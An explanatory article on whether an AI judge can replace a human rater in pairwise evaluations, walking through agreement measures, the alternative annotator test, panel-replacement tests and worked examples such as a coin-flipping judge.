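# Replacing a human rater with an AI judge: what a substitution test on pairwise verdicts can and cannot establish

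## Pairwise verdicts, agreement between raters, and what replacement means

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, usually those of other language models. It often gives pairwise verdicts, in which it receives a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one or, if the rules allow, calls a tie. Human raters did this work first and still do much of it. Replacing a human rater with an AI judge means counting the judge's verdicts in an evaluation where the rater's would have counted. A substitution test is a statistical test of whether the judge can replace a human rater without an unacceptable loss of agreement.

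*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example. A user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Answer A, from the base model LLaMA-13B, gives "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Answer B, from Vicuna-13B, which the researchers made by training LLaMA on conversations, has a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, picks B and faults A for repetition.

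Suppose three people rate the same pair independently. Two pick B, and the third finds both answers poor and votes for a tie. The judge also picks B, so it matches two of the three people, or 67%. Only one of the three possible pairings of people matches, or 33%. On this item the judge agrees with the human raters more often than they agree with one another, but that does not establish that B is the better answer.

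Researchers use AI judges mainly because human verdicts are slow and expensive. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-turn questions. Six models make 15 pairings, so one verdict per pairing on each question takes 1,200 comparisons, and a seventh model would add 480 more. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that specialist fields such as clinical summarization need expert raters, whose time is scarce, while a model's ratings cost next to nothing.

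A short program could mark the multiple-choice half of the Federal Reserve question, because one option is correct, but not the follow-up, which has many acceptable answers. Older metrics that count the overlap between an answer and a reference text can't mark it either, because there is no reference text. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) write in *ALTRA-TEST* that human judgment defines the correct label in tasks like this. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise assume that no verified answers exist and use the collective answers of several raters instead.

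### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but two raters who ignored the answers altogether would still match some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts that part and rescales the rest, so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. For two raters the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

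κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The table shows two invented cases of 40 pairs each.

| | Balanced picks | Lopsided picks |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pick A | 15 | 29 |
| First picks A, second picks B | 5 | 5 |
| First picks B, second picks A | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters pick B | 15 | 1 |
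| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In the balanced case, each rater picks A half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. In the lopsided case, each rater picks A on 34 pairs, or 85%. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so the same 75% raw agreement is barely above chance. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, warns of this effect in verdicts of A, B or tie when one model wins most of the comparisons.

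A low kappa of this kind does not prove that the raters were careless. If the label A always stands for the same system and that system really is better, few pairs are left to show whether a rater can tell good answers from bad. Shuffling the order of the answers so that each system appears as A half the time balances the verdicts and raises kappa to about 0.5, even though no rater has changed their mind about any answer. A kappa for pairwise verdicts therefore means little without the raw agreement and a statement of whether the labels stand for positions or for systems.

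Fleiss's kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it can also be used when some ratings are missing. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it equals 0.51 on the balanced table.

### Why the human–human figure is the yardstick

Without an answer key, researchers fall back on agreement between people. If two people rate separately and match well above chance, something common to both must be influencing their choices, and the obvious candidate is the pair of answers they are comparing. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, reason that people who label consistently presumably understand the instructions similarly. They treat reliability, meaning the same result under repetition or across raters, as a prerequisite for validity, meaning that a verdict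 reflects the quality under study. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since two raters with the same bias toward long answers would also agree.

The inference also needs the raters to work apart. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which checks an AI judge against two human raters, kept each from seeing the other's labels or the judge's. The precaution matters, to go by what Zheng and colleagues observed when they showed GPT-4's judgment to raters who had chosen differently. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A vote that moves for this reason raises the agreement figure without adding a second look at the answers. (Separate rating does not make errors independent, which is a stronger condition.)

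Agreement between human raters varies widely with the task. Omar and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha for human raters on several sets of preference data and found 0.28 for MultiPref, a collection of preferences between text answers, 0.12 for a set of generated images and 0.01 for one of synthetic speech. On a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons with three expert raters, Calderon and colleagues report raw agreement of 66% and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49. A judge that matches people two times in three would therefore do about as well as an expert on MT-Bench, but far worse than a human rater on a task where people rarely disagree. Calderon and colleagues note that no established criterion determines whether an F1 score (a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 is sufficient.

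Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons and human raters agreed with one another on 81%, against 50% for random picking. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random picking. Excluding ties removes about a third of the comparisons, those on which a rater could not decide or GPT-4 changed its pick when the answers swapped places, so the higher figures cover only the easier comparisons.

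A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the more popular answer more consistently. Suppose each person independently picks that answer on 90% of pairs. Two such people agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, but a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with each of them on 90%.

A common mistake is to compare a judge's agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between two people. A majority vote is steadier than a single person, so it is easier to match. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people to choose the more persuasive of two arguments, and any two of them matched on only 56% of pairs (alpha 0.118). The AI judge matched the majority vote on 72%, which the paper calls substantially above the human baseline. On the simple model just used, people who match one another 56% of the time would match the majority of a large panel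 about 67% of the time. Compared with that 67%, the judge still leads, but by much less. The paper also compares the judge with one left-out person on the same pairs, which is fairer.

The human agreement rate used for comparison must also come from the same items. *MindTailor* (2026), which presents an emotional-support system, uses the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench. Those figures come from graduate students comparing 2023 chatbots on general questions, and they depend heavily on which chatbots were compared. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models widened. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) more carefully collects its own labels from five experts. On the three qualities it scores, the judge's kappa against the experts' combined label is 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84,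 and the ranges between pairs of experts are 0.62–0.88, 0.82–0.91 and 0.74–0.90. The paper cites this as support for using the judges to score the whole benchmark.

Similar agreement rates in a small sample are weak evidence that a judge matches human raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), while the raters agreed with one another on 88.9% of 90 (kappa 0.76). It concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. But with 90 comparisons, the human figure alone has a standard error of roughly 3.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a judge that equals the raters or one that is several points worse. Substitution tests address this by setting a margin, the largest shortfall the researcher will tolerate, and requiring evidence that the judge stays within it.

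### Four things that replacement can mean

"The judge can replace a human rater" may carry any of four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

The narrowest is that the judge gives the same picks. Agreement measures this directly, at least for items like those in the sample.

A stronger claim is that the judge shares people's preferences, so that it chooses on the same grounds and would keep matching them if the answers changed. Zheng and colleagues report results that give a good reason to separate this claim from agreement, though they don't draw the connection themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, three judges matched users' votes at similar rates, excluding ties: GPT-4 on 87%, Claude-v1 on 84% and GPT-3.5 on 83%. In another experiment, the researchers padded 23 answers containing lists with a rephrased copy of each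 list that added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. Judges that differ this sharply cannot all be choosing on the grounds that people use, yet the difference barely shows in their agreement rates. Kim makes the point more generally: high agreement does not establish that judge and human are rating the same thing.

Claiming that the judge is right as often as a human rater requires a correct answer that does not depend on the raters' opinions, as in mathematics. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. When Zheng and colleagues first had it solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the Federal Reserve example. It called answer B accurate, although B states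 that the bond purchases may push mortgage and loan rates up, when such purchases ordinarily push them down. B is probably still the better answer, but if the three human raters also missed the error, their agreement with the judge would not reveal it. Omar and colleagues concede that their own test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

Finally, the claim may be that the judge leads to the same conclusion about which system is better. This is often the purpose of the evaluation, and the claim can hold or fail largely regardless of the agreement rate. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 52 of 100 pairs. A judge that disagrees with them on ten pairs, each time in favour of Y, gives X only 42 and reverses the result despite 90% agreement. Another judge disagrees on thirty pairs, fifteen in each direction, and leaves X at 52 with 70% agreement. In the MT-Bench data,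 average win rates under AI judges were close to those under human raters, but Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher than people did, and GPT-4 gave its own a win rate 10% higher. Zheng and colleagues thought there was too little data to call this self-preference.

Researchers disagree about which of these claims a substitution test can support. Calderon and colleagues hold that a judge may replace a human rater if it represents the rest of the group as well as that rater does, after allowing for the judge's lower cost. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that agreement with people is only one aspect of validity, and a doubtful one when the human ratings may not measure what researchers want. Kim and other statisticians who work on corrected evaluation would keep human ratings as the quantity to estimate and use the judge's ratings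 to make estimates from a limited human sample more precise.

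## The case for replacement: testing the judge against each human rater in turn

A team that needs verdicts on thousands of pairs of answers, with no answer key, usually hires people and treats the answer most of them prefer as the better one. The team accepts that these people will disagree on some pairs. The case for replacement is that if people define the right answer, the alternative to an AI judge is one more hired person, so the judge only has to be about as good as that person. Calderon and colleagues, who turned this idea into a test, would even accept a somewhat worse judge because it costs so much less. Comparing the judge with a person also adjusts the standard to the task, which a fixed agreement threshold cannot do.

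### The 2023 comparison on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They found that GPT-4 agreed with humans slightly more often than humans agreed with each other, and concluded that AI judges are a promising alternative to human evaluation. The rates given earlier, 85% against 81% without ties and 66% against 63% with them, are for the first turn of the MT-Bench conversations. On the second turn, GPT-4 again led without ties (85% against 82%) but trailed slightly with them (66% against 67%).

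These figures depend on how the researchers treated ties. GPT-4's ties include every pair on which it changed its pick when the answers were swapped. Such a tie may only mean that the order swayed GPT-4, yet it counts as agreement with a human rater who called a tie because they saw no clear winner. In a separate experiment with pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 kept its pick after the swap in only 65% of cases.

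Leaving ties out creates a different problem, because the two agreement rates then cover different pairs. The 85% comes from 859 comparisons on which neither GPT-4 nor the person called a tie, and the 81% from 479 on which neither of two people did. Pairs on which GPT-4 did not pick a winner are excluded from the 85% but can still count toward the 81%. Even if both sets were equally hard, the 4-point lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, treating the votes as independent. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 matches people better than they match one another, and somewhat better evidence that it is not far behind. But Zheng and colleagues did not set a limit in advance on how far behind would be acceptable.

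### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues presented the alternative annotator test in July 2025. It compares the judge with each human rater in turn on the same items, using the remaining raters as the standard. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters, because with only two, leaving one out makes the standard a single person's opinion.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and the judge each rate the same 100 pairs of answers, always picking A or B. The test first leaves out Ana. On each pair, Ana's score is the share of Ben and Carla's picks that match hers, and the judge's score is the share that match the judge's.

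Ben and Carla disagree on 30 pairs. Any pick on those pairs matches exactly one of the two raters, so Ana and the judge both score 0.5. The other 70 pairs divide as follows.

| Pairs on which Ben and Carla agree | Number |
|---|---|
| Ana and the judge both match them | 43 |
| Only Ana matches them | 12 |
| Only the judge matches them | 10 |
| Neither matches them | 5 |

The judge gets a win on every pair where its score is at least as high as Ana's, and Ana gets a win on every pair where hers is at least as high as the judge's, so a tie gives both a win. The judge has 88 wins (every pair except the 12 on which only Ana matches), and Ana has 90. The judge's share of wins, 0.88, is its advantage probability against Ana. Ana's share is 0.90, so the judge's shortfall is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02.

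The researcher then checks whether the shortfall is convincingly smaller than the margin, which Calderon and colleagues write as ε. They use a paired t-test. Each pair contributes a difference d, which is 1 if only Ana wins, −1 if only the judge wins and 0 if they tie. The test statistic is

t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of pairs. Here the mean is 0.02, s is 0.47 and n is 100, so the standard error is 0.047. With a margin of 0.2, t = (0.02 − 0.2) / 0.047, or about −3.8. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −1.7. The hypothesis under test is that the judge's shortfall is as large as the margin or larger. The one-sided p-values are about 0.0001 and 0.046, so taken alone, either result would reject that hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

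The same procedure follows with Ben left out, then Carla. Assume the counts are the same each time, which is possible if all three raters agree on 55 pairs and each is the odd one out on 15. Running three tests gives three chances of a false rejection, and the tests are not independent, because Ana's picks help set the standard for Ben and Carla. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. For three tests at the 5% level, the thresholds are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The procedure rejects the hypothesis with the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, along with any hypothesis that has a smaller p-value.

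The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of raters for whom the test rejects the hypothesis, is at least half, which here means two of the three raters. At a margin of 0.2, all three p-values are far below their thresholds, so the winning rate is 100% and the judge passes. At 0.1, all three p-values are 0.046, which is not low enough, so the winning rate is zero and the judge fails. The correction alone causes this failure, and about 135 pairs in the same proportions would be enough for the judge to pass at 0.1.

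Counting raters prevents one very weak rater from deciding the result. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, and a model scores 70. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

A pass does not mean that the judge is better than the raters. In the example it is slightly worse than each of them. Calderon and colleagues describe a rejection as an advantage for the judge after allowing for cost, but Omar and colleagues more plainly classify the procedure as a test of non-inferiority, meaning that the judge is worse by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. (Some tests on mixed panels of people and models require equivalence instead.)

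With three raters who each pick A or B, the shortfall averaged over the raters equals the rate at which they agree with one another minus the rate at which the judge agrees with them. Ana, Ben and Carla agree with one another on 70% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 68%, so the average shortfall is about 0.02. With a margin of 0.2, a judge could pass even if it agreed with people almost 20 percentage points less often than they agree with one another.

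### How large a margin, and how many pairs

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained workers or undergraduates, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because they cost more, so replacing them saves more, and because they are usually more reliable. Researchers may use any margin they can justify, and Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the considerations. But a hospital might pay a great deal for expert ratings because errors are dangerous, and that danger would be a reason for a smaller margin even though the savings are large.

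The range of margins is based partly on how four models performed. At margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. These results show at which margins the test separates models, but not how much loss of agreement is acceptable in a given evaluation, which depends on what the ratings are for.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a sample of 50 to 100 items and a minimum of 30, below which the t-test becomes unreliable. They repeatedly drew three raters and varying numbers of items from their datasets and applied the test to the best model for each. At a margin of 0.2, the model began to pass before 100 items in most cases, and before 50 in half of them. At 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. In simulations where they set the error rates of the judge and the raters, a judge exactly as noisy as the raters also passed at 0.2 with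 fewer than 50 items, but it did not pass at margins below 0.1. A small study with a strict margin will therefore often fail a judge that is as good as a human rater.

The number of items each rater judges matters, as well as the total number of items. For its comparison of persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* recruited 288 raters but gave each only ten pairs. The test for each rater had so little power that the winning rate was uninformative, so the paper used the advantage probability instead.

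### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash from Google, and small open models from Meta and Mistral. The open models could not process images, so the two image tasks used only the other four. The table gives the results on the full datasets with zero-shot prompts, which contain instructions but no worked examples.

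| Dataset | Task | Human raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Pick the better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
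| CEBaB-A | Label opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Score summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Score the quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Give the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in words | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

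Twenty-five of the 56 combinations passed. Results also varied within the skin-lesion dataset, where every model passed when scoring colour but did worse on symmetry and border. Current models are much stronger than these six, so the failures are weak evidence about today's judges, but they show that a researcher could not have assumed a model would pass.

MT-Bench is the only one of the ten datasets that consists of pairwise verdicts, and every model had a winning rate of zero on it in the first round. Calderon and colleagues ran a second round on five datasets, including MT-Bench, using prompts with four examples, prompts that asked for reasoning first, and combinations of models. Two models with example-based prompts then passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset of the ten on which no judge passed under any prompt. The best result on MT-Bench was from GPT-4o with reasoning,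 which had an average winning rate of 0.40 over repeated draws of 100 items.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. Part of the explanation is that Calderon and colleagues included ties, and including them removes much of GPT-4's lead in the 2023 figures. They also used different models and, for the zero-shot round, a prompt that asked for a verdict with no explanation. The sample was also small, with 120 comparisons and an average of 82 per rater. Nearly every comparison had only two raters (the average was 2.05), so leaving one out left a single person as the standard. This is close to the design that Calderon and colleagues advise against. GPT-4o matched the majority vote on 68% of comparisons. It failed the test because the data could not rule out a shortfall of 0.2, which does not show that it was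 worse than the raters.

On WAX, by contrast, GPT-4o passed even at the stricter margin of 0.1, though it matched the majority on only 38% of items. Raters chose among 16 possible relations between words, and any two raters agreed on only 33% of items. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that having many categories makes the test easier to pass when raters are unreliable. The judge and the left-out rater then often both fail to match the other raters, and each such tie counts as a win for the judge.

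Other researchers already use the test to choose judges. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the *LEXAM* benchmark from 340 law exams. Two of them, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the prompt for grading long answers, and the team used the test to compare candidate judges with human experts. They chose a combination of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 that takes the lowest of the three scores, and used it to grade answers from 35 models. They say others may use any judge that passes. The judges in this study compare each answer with a professor's model answer, so agreement with the experts is not the only check on them. But Fan and colleagues also describe the judges that passed as outperforming human ones, which a pass establishes only when the margin is zero.

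### What a coin-flipping judge would score

A sound test should reject a judge that chooses between A and B by flipping a coin, because its verdicts don't depend on the answers. Calderon and colleagues do not calculate how such a judge would do, but the calculation here follows from their definitions.

Take three raters who always pick A or B, each picking A half the time, and let every two of them have the same Cohen's kappa, κ. Agreement expected by chance is then 50%, so two raters agree on a share (1 + κ)/2 of pairs. The coin agrees with any rater on half of them. Its shortfall is the difference:

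(1 + κ)/2 − 1/2 = κ/2

The coin is therefore within the margin whenever kappa is less than twice the margin. That threshold is 0.4 for experts, 0.3 for skilled raters and 0.2 for crowd workers.

The advantage probability takes one more step. The coin loses to the left-out rater only if all three raters agree and the coin lands on the other answer. Let u be the share of pairs on which all three agree. Two given raters agree on all of those pairs and on a third of the others, so (1 + κ)/2 = u + (1 − u)/3, which gives u = (1 + 3κ)/4. The coin loses on half of these pairs, so its advantage probability is

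1 − (1 + 3κ)/8 = (7 − 3κ)/8

| Kappa between raters | Human–human agreement | Coin's shortfall | Coin's advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 87.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.125 | 78.1% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.2 | 72.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.3 | 65.0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.4 | 57.5% |

Ana, Ben and Carla have a kappa of 0.4 if their picks are balanced. The judge's advantage probability in that example is 88%, while flipping a coin would get 72.5% on the same pairs. Calderon and colleagues recommend the advantage probability for comparing judges because it is easy to interpret and does not depend on the margin. Without the coin's score for comparison, however, it is hard to interpret, and 88% can seem close to perfect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where the raters' alpha was 0.118, a coin would score about 83% if each pair had three raters.

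A judge within the margin passes only if the sample is large enough to show it. With a kappa of 0.25 and a margin of 0.2, the coin's shortfall is 0.075 below the margin, and the standard deviation of d is about 0.54. After the correction for three tests, t has to reach roughly −1.9 to −2.1. The coin's average t reaches that range with 195 to 230 pairs, so the coin has about an even chance of passing with a little over 200. It would usually fail with 100 pairs and pass with 500.

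Calderon and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they acknowledge that a model might pass if researchers deliberately compare it with weak raters who barely agree. They recommend reporting human–human agreement in every study and, when it is low, using a margin of 0.1 or less and collecting more items. The smaller margin excludes the coin in the case just described, because its shortfall is 0.125. But it does not help when kappa is below 0.2, and Omar and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.12 for one set of generated images. At that level of agreement the coin's shortfall is 0.06, so even at a margin of 0.1 it would have about an even chance of passing with some 700 pairs. Collecting more items would then make the coin more likely to pass, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that its shortfall is within the margin.

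Calderon and colleagues also argue that the test is meant to find out whether the judge is a comparable alternative to hiring people, so a judge should pass if the people are no more reliable. By that reasoning the coin's pass is correct, because if raters scarcely agree, another rater adds little more than a coin would. This is a fair defence of the test as a comparison, but it undermines the conclusion researchers want to draw from a pass, since nobody would use a coin to evaluate chatbots. If a coin passes, that is a reason to distrust the human ratings too. Researchers can guard against such a pass by setting the margin well below half of kappa, or by running a simulated coin through the test on their own data and checking that it fails.

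A judge can also pass without reading the answers if one verdict is very common. In SummEval, human raters gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency with the source. Calderon and colleagues concede that a model that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the left-out rater on at least 89% of items. The small Mistral model gave a 5 in 97% of cases and was the only one of the six to pass on consistency, although its scores correlated with the human scores at just 0.10.

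Their solution is to weight each item by how rare its majority verdict is, so the few low-scoring summaries count as much as the many high-scoring ones. Pairwise verdicts can have the same problem when one system wins nearly every comparison and the judge recognizes its style. Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't fix this, so the weights would have to depend on which system won. Such weighting doesn't affect the coin in the calculation above, because the verdicts there are already balanced.

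### Why the majority vote is the perfect judge

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge achieves an advantage probability of 100% if it always gives the majority vote of all the raters, including the one left out. If the left-out rater voted with the majority, the judge and the rater tie. If the rater voted against the majority, the majority's answer had at least as many votes as the rater's. Leaving the rater out removes one vote from the rater's answer and none from the majority's, so the judge matches more of the remaining raters than the left-out rater does. The judge therefore ties or wins on every item. For numerical scores, a judge that always gives the average of all the raters' scores also achieves 100%.

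In the 100-pair example, such a judge would agree with the raters on 85% of picks, much more than the 70% on which they agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues calculated the corresponding figure for the first turn of MT-Bench and treated it as the upper limit for GPT-4. The majority vote agreed with individual raters on 90% of comparisons without ties and 81% with ties. Without ties, GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between human–human agreement and that limit, but with ties its 66% is much closer to the human figure of 63%.

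The theorem shows that the test rewards a judge for being typical. A judge can beat every rater by predicting what most people will pick, without noticing anything they miss. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Judge's Verdict*, where 54 models and three human raters scored 1,994 answers against a reference instead of choosing between two answers. The average kappa between the human raters was 0.801, and a few models had a higher average kappa with them, up to 0.813. Han and colleagues say this could reflect greater reliability or an oversimplification of complex judgments. We can't tell which from agreement figures, since both would bring a judge closer to the majority.

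A judge can even do worse on this test by noticing an error that people miss. Suppose all three raters prefer an answer that contains a factual error, and the judge catches it and picks the other answer. The judge then loses to each rater on that pair. If only Carla catches the error, a judge that sides with her ties with all three raters, while one that sides with Ana and Ben ties with them and beats Carla. These outcomes are correct by definition if people define the right answer, but if the raters can be wrong, the test penalizes a judge for being more accurate than they are.

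The result therefore depends heavily on who the raters are. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible and suggest giving more weight to better-qualified raters, or to minority opinions where the task is subjective. For teams that can afford only one expert, they offer a version that treats the expert's verdicts as correct and compares how often the judge and a group of non-experts match them. The judge can look good in this comparison because the non-experts are weak, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot fully prevent this.

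## Tests that put the judge into a panel of human raters

The leave-one-out test of Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each person separately, so every person has to rate many of the same items. Large preference datasets often don't meet this condition, because hundreds of people contribute a few verdicts each. Other tests use the panel as a whole. The researcher measures how well the human raters agree, replaces some of their labels with the judge's, and measures the agreement again.

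Both tests below use Krippendorff's alpha, which behaves much like an average of the agreement between every pair of raters in the panel. Replacing one rater changes only the pairs that include that rater, so the same judge has less effect on alpha in a large panel than in a small one.

### Replacing one rater's labels throughout

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Statistical Turing Test". The judge passes if replacing a human rater with it leaves the panel's agreement practically unchanged.

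The researcher computes alpha for a group of people who have rated a common set of items, then replaces all of the first rater's labels with the judge's and computes alpha again. The researcher does the same for each of the other raters in turn, restoring the previous rater's labels each time. To see how much the results depend on the choice of items, the researcher repeats the whole calculation on random samples of the items, drawn with repeats allowed. This is called a bootstrap, and He and colleagues use 300 rounds of it for their main results.

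To show that the two alphas are practically equal, and not just too uncertain to tell apart, He and colleagues use two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a rise in alpha as large as a set margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a fall that large. The judge passes only if both p-values are low enough. The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the difference in alpha between the human group and a second group of people who rated the same items, so the judge must change alpha less than switching to the other group would.

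The requirement for two human groups is hard to meet. Of the eleven public datasets that He and colleagues considered, two qualified. MovieLens contains film ratings on a five-point scale, and PolitiFact contains crowd workers' ratings, on a three-point scale, of how true politicians' statements are. Neither consists of pairwise verdicts. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and random labels served as a control.

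| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He et al. conclude that models can replace people more readily in matters of taste than in fact-checking, and say the replacement lowered reliability on PolitiFact. But alpha rose slightly on PolitiFact in their own averages, from 0.098 to 0.100. The random labels lowered alpha, yet they came closer to passing than the model did.

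The more likely explanation is that the test could not distinguish a good judge from a bad one on this dataset. The margin had a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, almost as large as the margin itself. The group also had 43 people, so replacing one affects on average only 2 in 43 of the pairings. A judge whose agreement with people was no better than chance would therefore lower alpha by only about 0.005, far less than the average margin. He et al. themselves show that the effect of a replacement is inversely proportional to the number of raters, but they don't reduce the margin to match.

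Another weakness is that their t-tests treat each bootstrap result as a separate observation, so running more rounds on the same data can lower the p-value of a judge that is within the margin. He and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 rounds, and on MovieLens the p-values tended to fall as the rounds increased. They take this as a sign of stability, but extra resampling adds no information about the judge.

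### Replacing one label on each item

Omar and colleagues also use a mixed panel but replace labels item by item. In each round of their AltRA-Test, the researcher draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and k human labels for each item, normally three. For each item, the judge's label replaces one of these labels at random to form the mixed panel. The researcher computes alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels, subtracts the all-human alpha from the mixed alpha, and adds the margin. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds.

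Suppose five people compared two answers and voted A, A, A, B and B, and the judge picks A. One round might draw the votes A, A and B, so only one of the three pairs of votes on this item agrees. Replacing the B with the judge's A makes all three pairs agree, while replacing an A changes nothing.

The test doesn't require the researcher to know who cast which vote, so the raters can differ from one item to the next, as long as each item has at least three human labels. This makes the test usable on far more data. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, nine met the requirements of the leave-one-out test and only one met those of He and colleagues. In a set of hate-speech ratings, 7,912 people had labelled about six items each. Seven of the datasets did not identify the raters. The test would also suit *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where each rater judged too few pairs for the leave-one-out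 test, provided that each pair had three verdicts.

### How much agreement the judge may cost

The margin in AltRA-Test depends on how much people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

R_h is the alpha of the human panels, so 1 − R_h is their disagreement. The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, by default 0.1 (10%). k_c is the panel size for which the researcher set c, here three, and k is the size in use. The ratio k_c / k reduces the margin for larger panels, the correction that the test of He and colleagues lacks. With panels of three, the formula becomes c(1 − R_h).

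On MultiPref, where human agreement is 0.28, the margin is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. Omar and colleagues do not translate this into agreement between the judge and a person, but the calculation is short if alpha is treated as the average agreement over pairings. A panel of three has three pairings, and after the replacement two of them include the judge. If the judge's agreement with people is x, the mixed panel has an alpha of (0.28 + 2x) / 3. This has to exceed 0.28 − 0.072 = 0.208, so x has to exceed 0.172. With enough items, then, a judge will pass on MultiPref if its agreement with people is above about 0.17, against 0.28 between people. (The averaging is exact if the judge uses each label as often as people do.)

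For any level of human agreement, the same steps give

x > R_h − 0.15(1 − R_h)

The default therefore lets the judge disagree with people 15% more than people disagree with one another. The figure is higher than 10% because one pairing in the panel is still between two people, which dilutes the judge's effect.

A judge that flips a coin has an x of zero, so it is within the margin only if human agreement is below 0.15 / 1.15, or about 0.13. Omar and colleagues found a slightly lower limit when they simulated a judge that assigned random labels to 200 items. It never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when agreement was below 0.05. The two limits are compatible because, when human agreement is just below 0.13, a coin-flipping judge is within the margin but too close to its edge for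 a test on 200 items to confirm it. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

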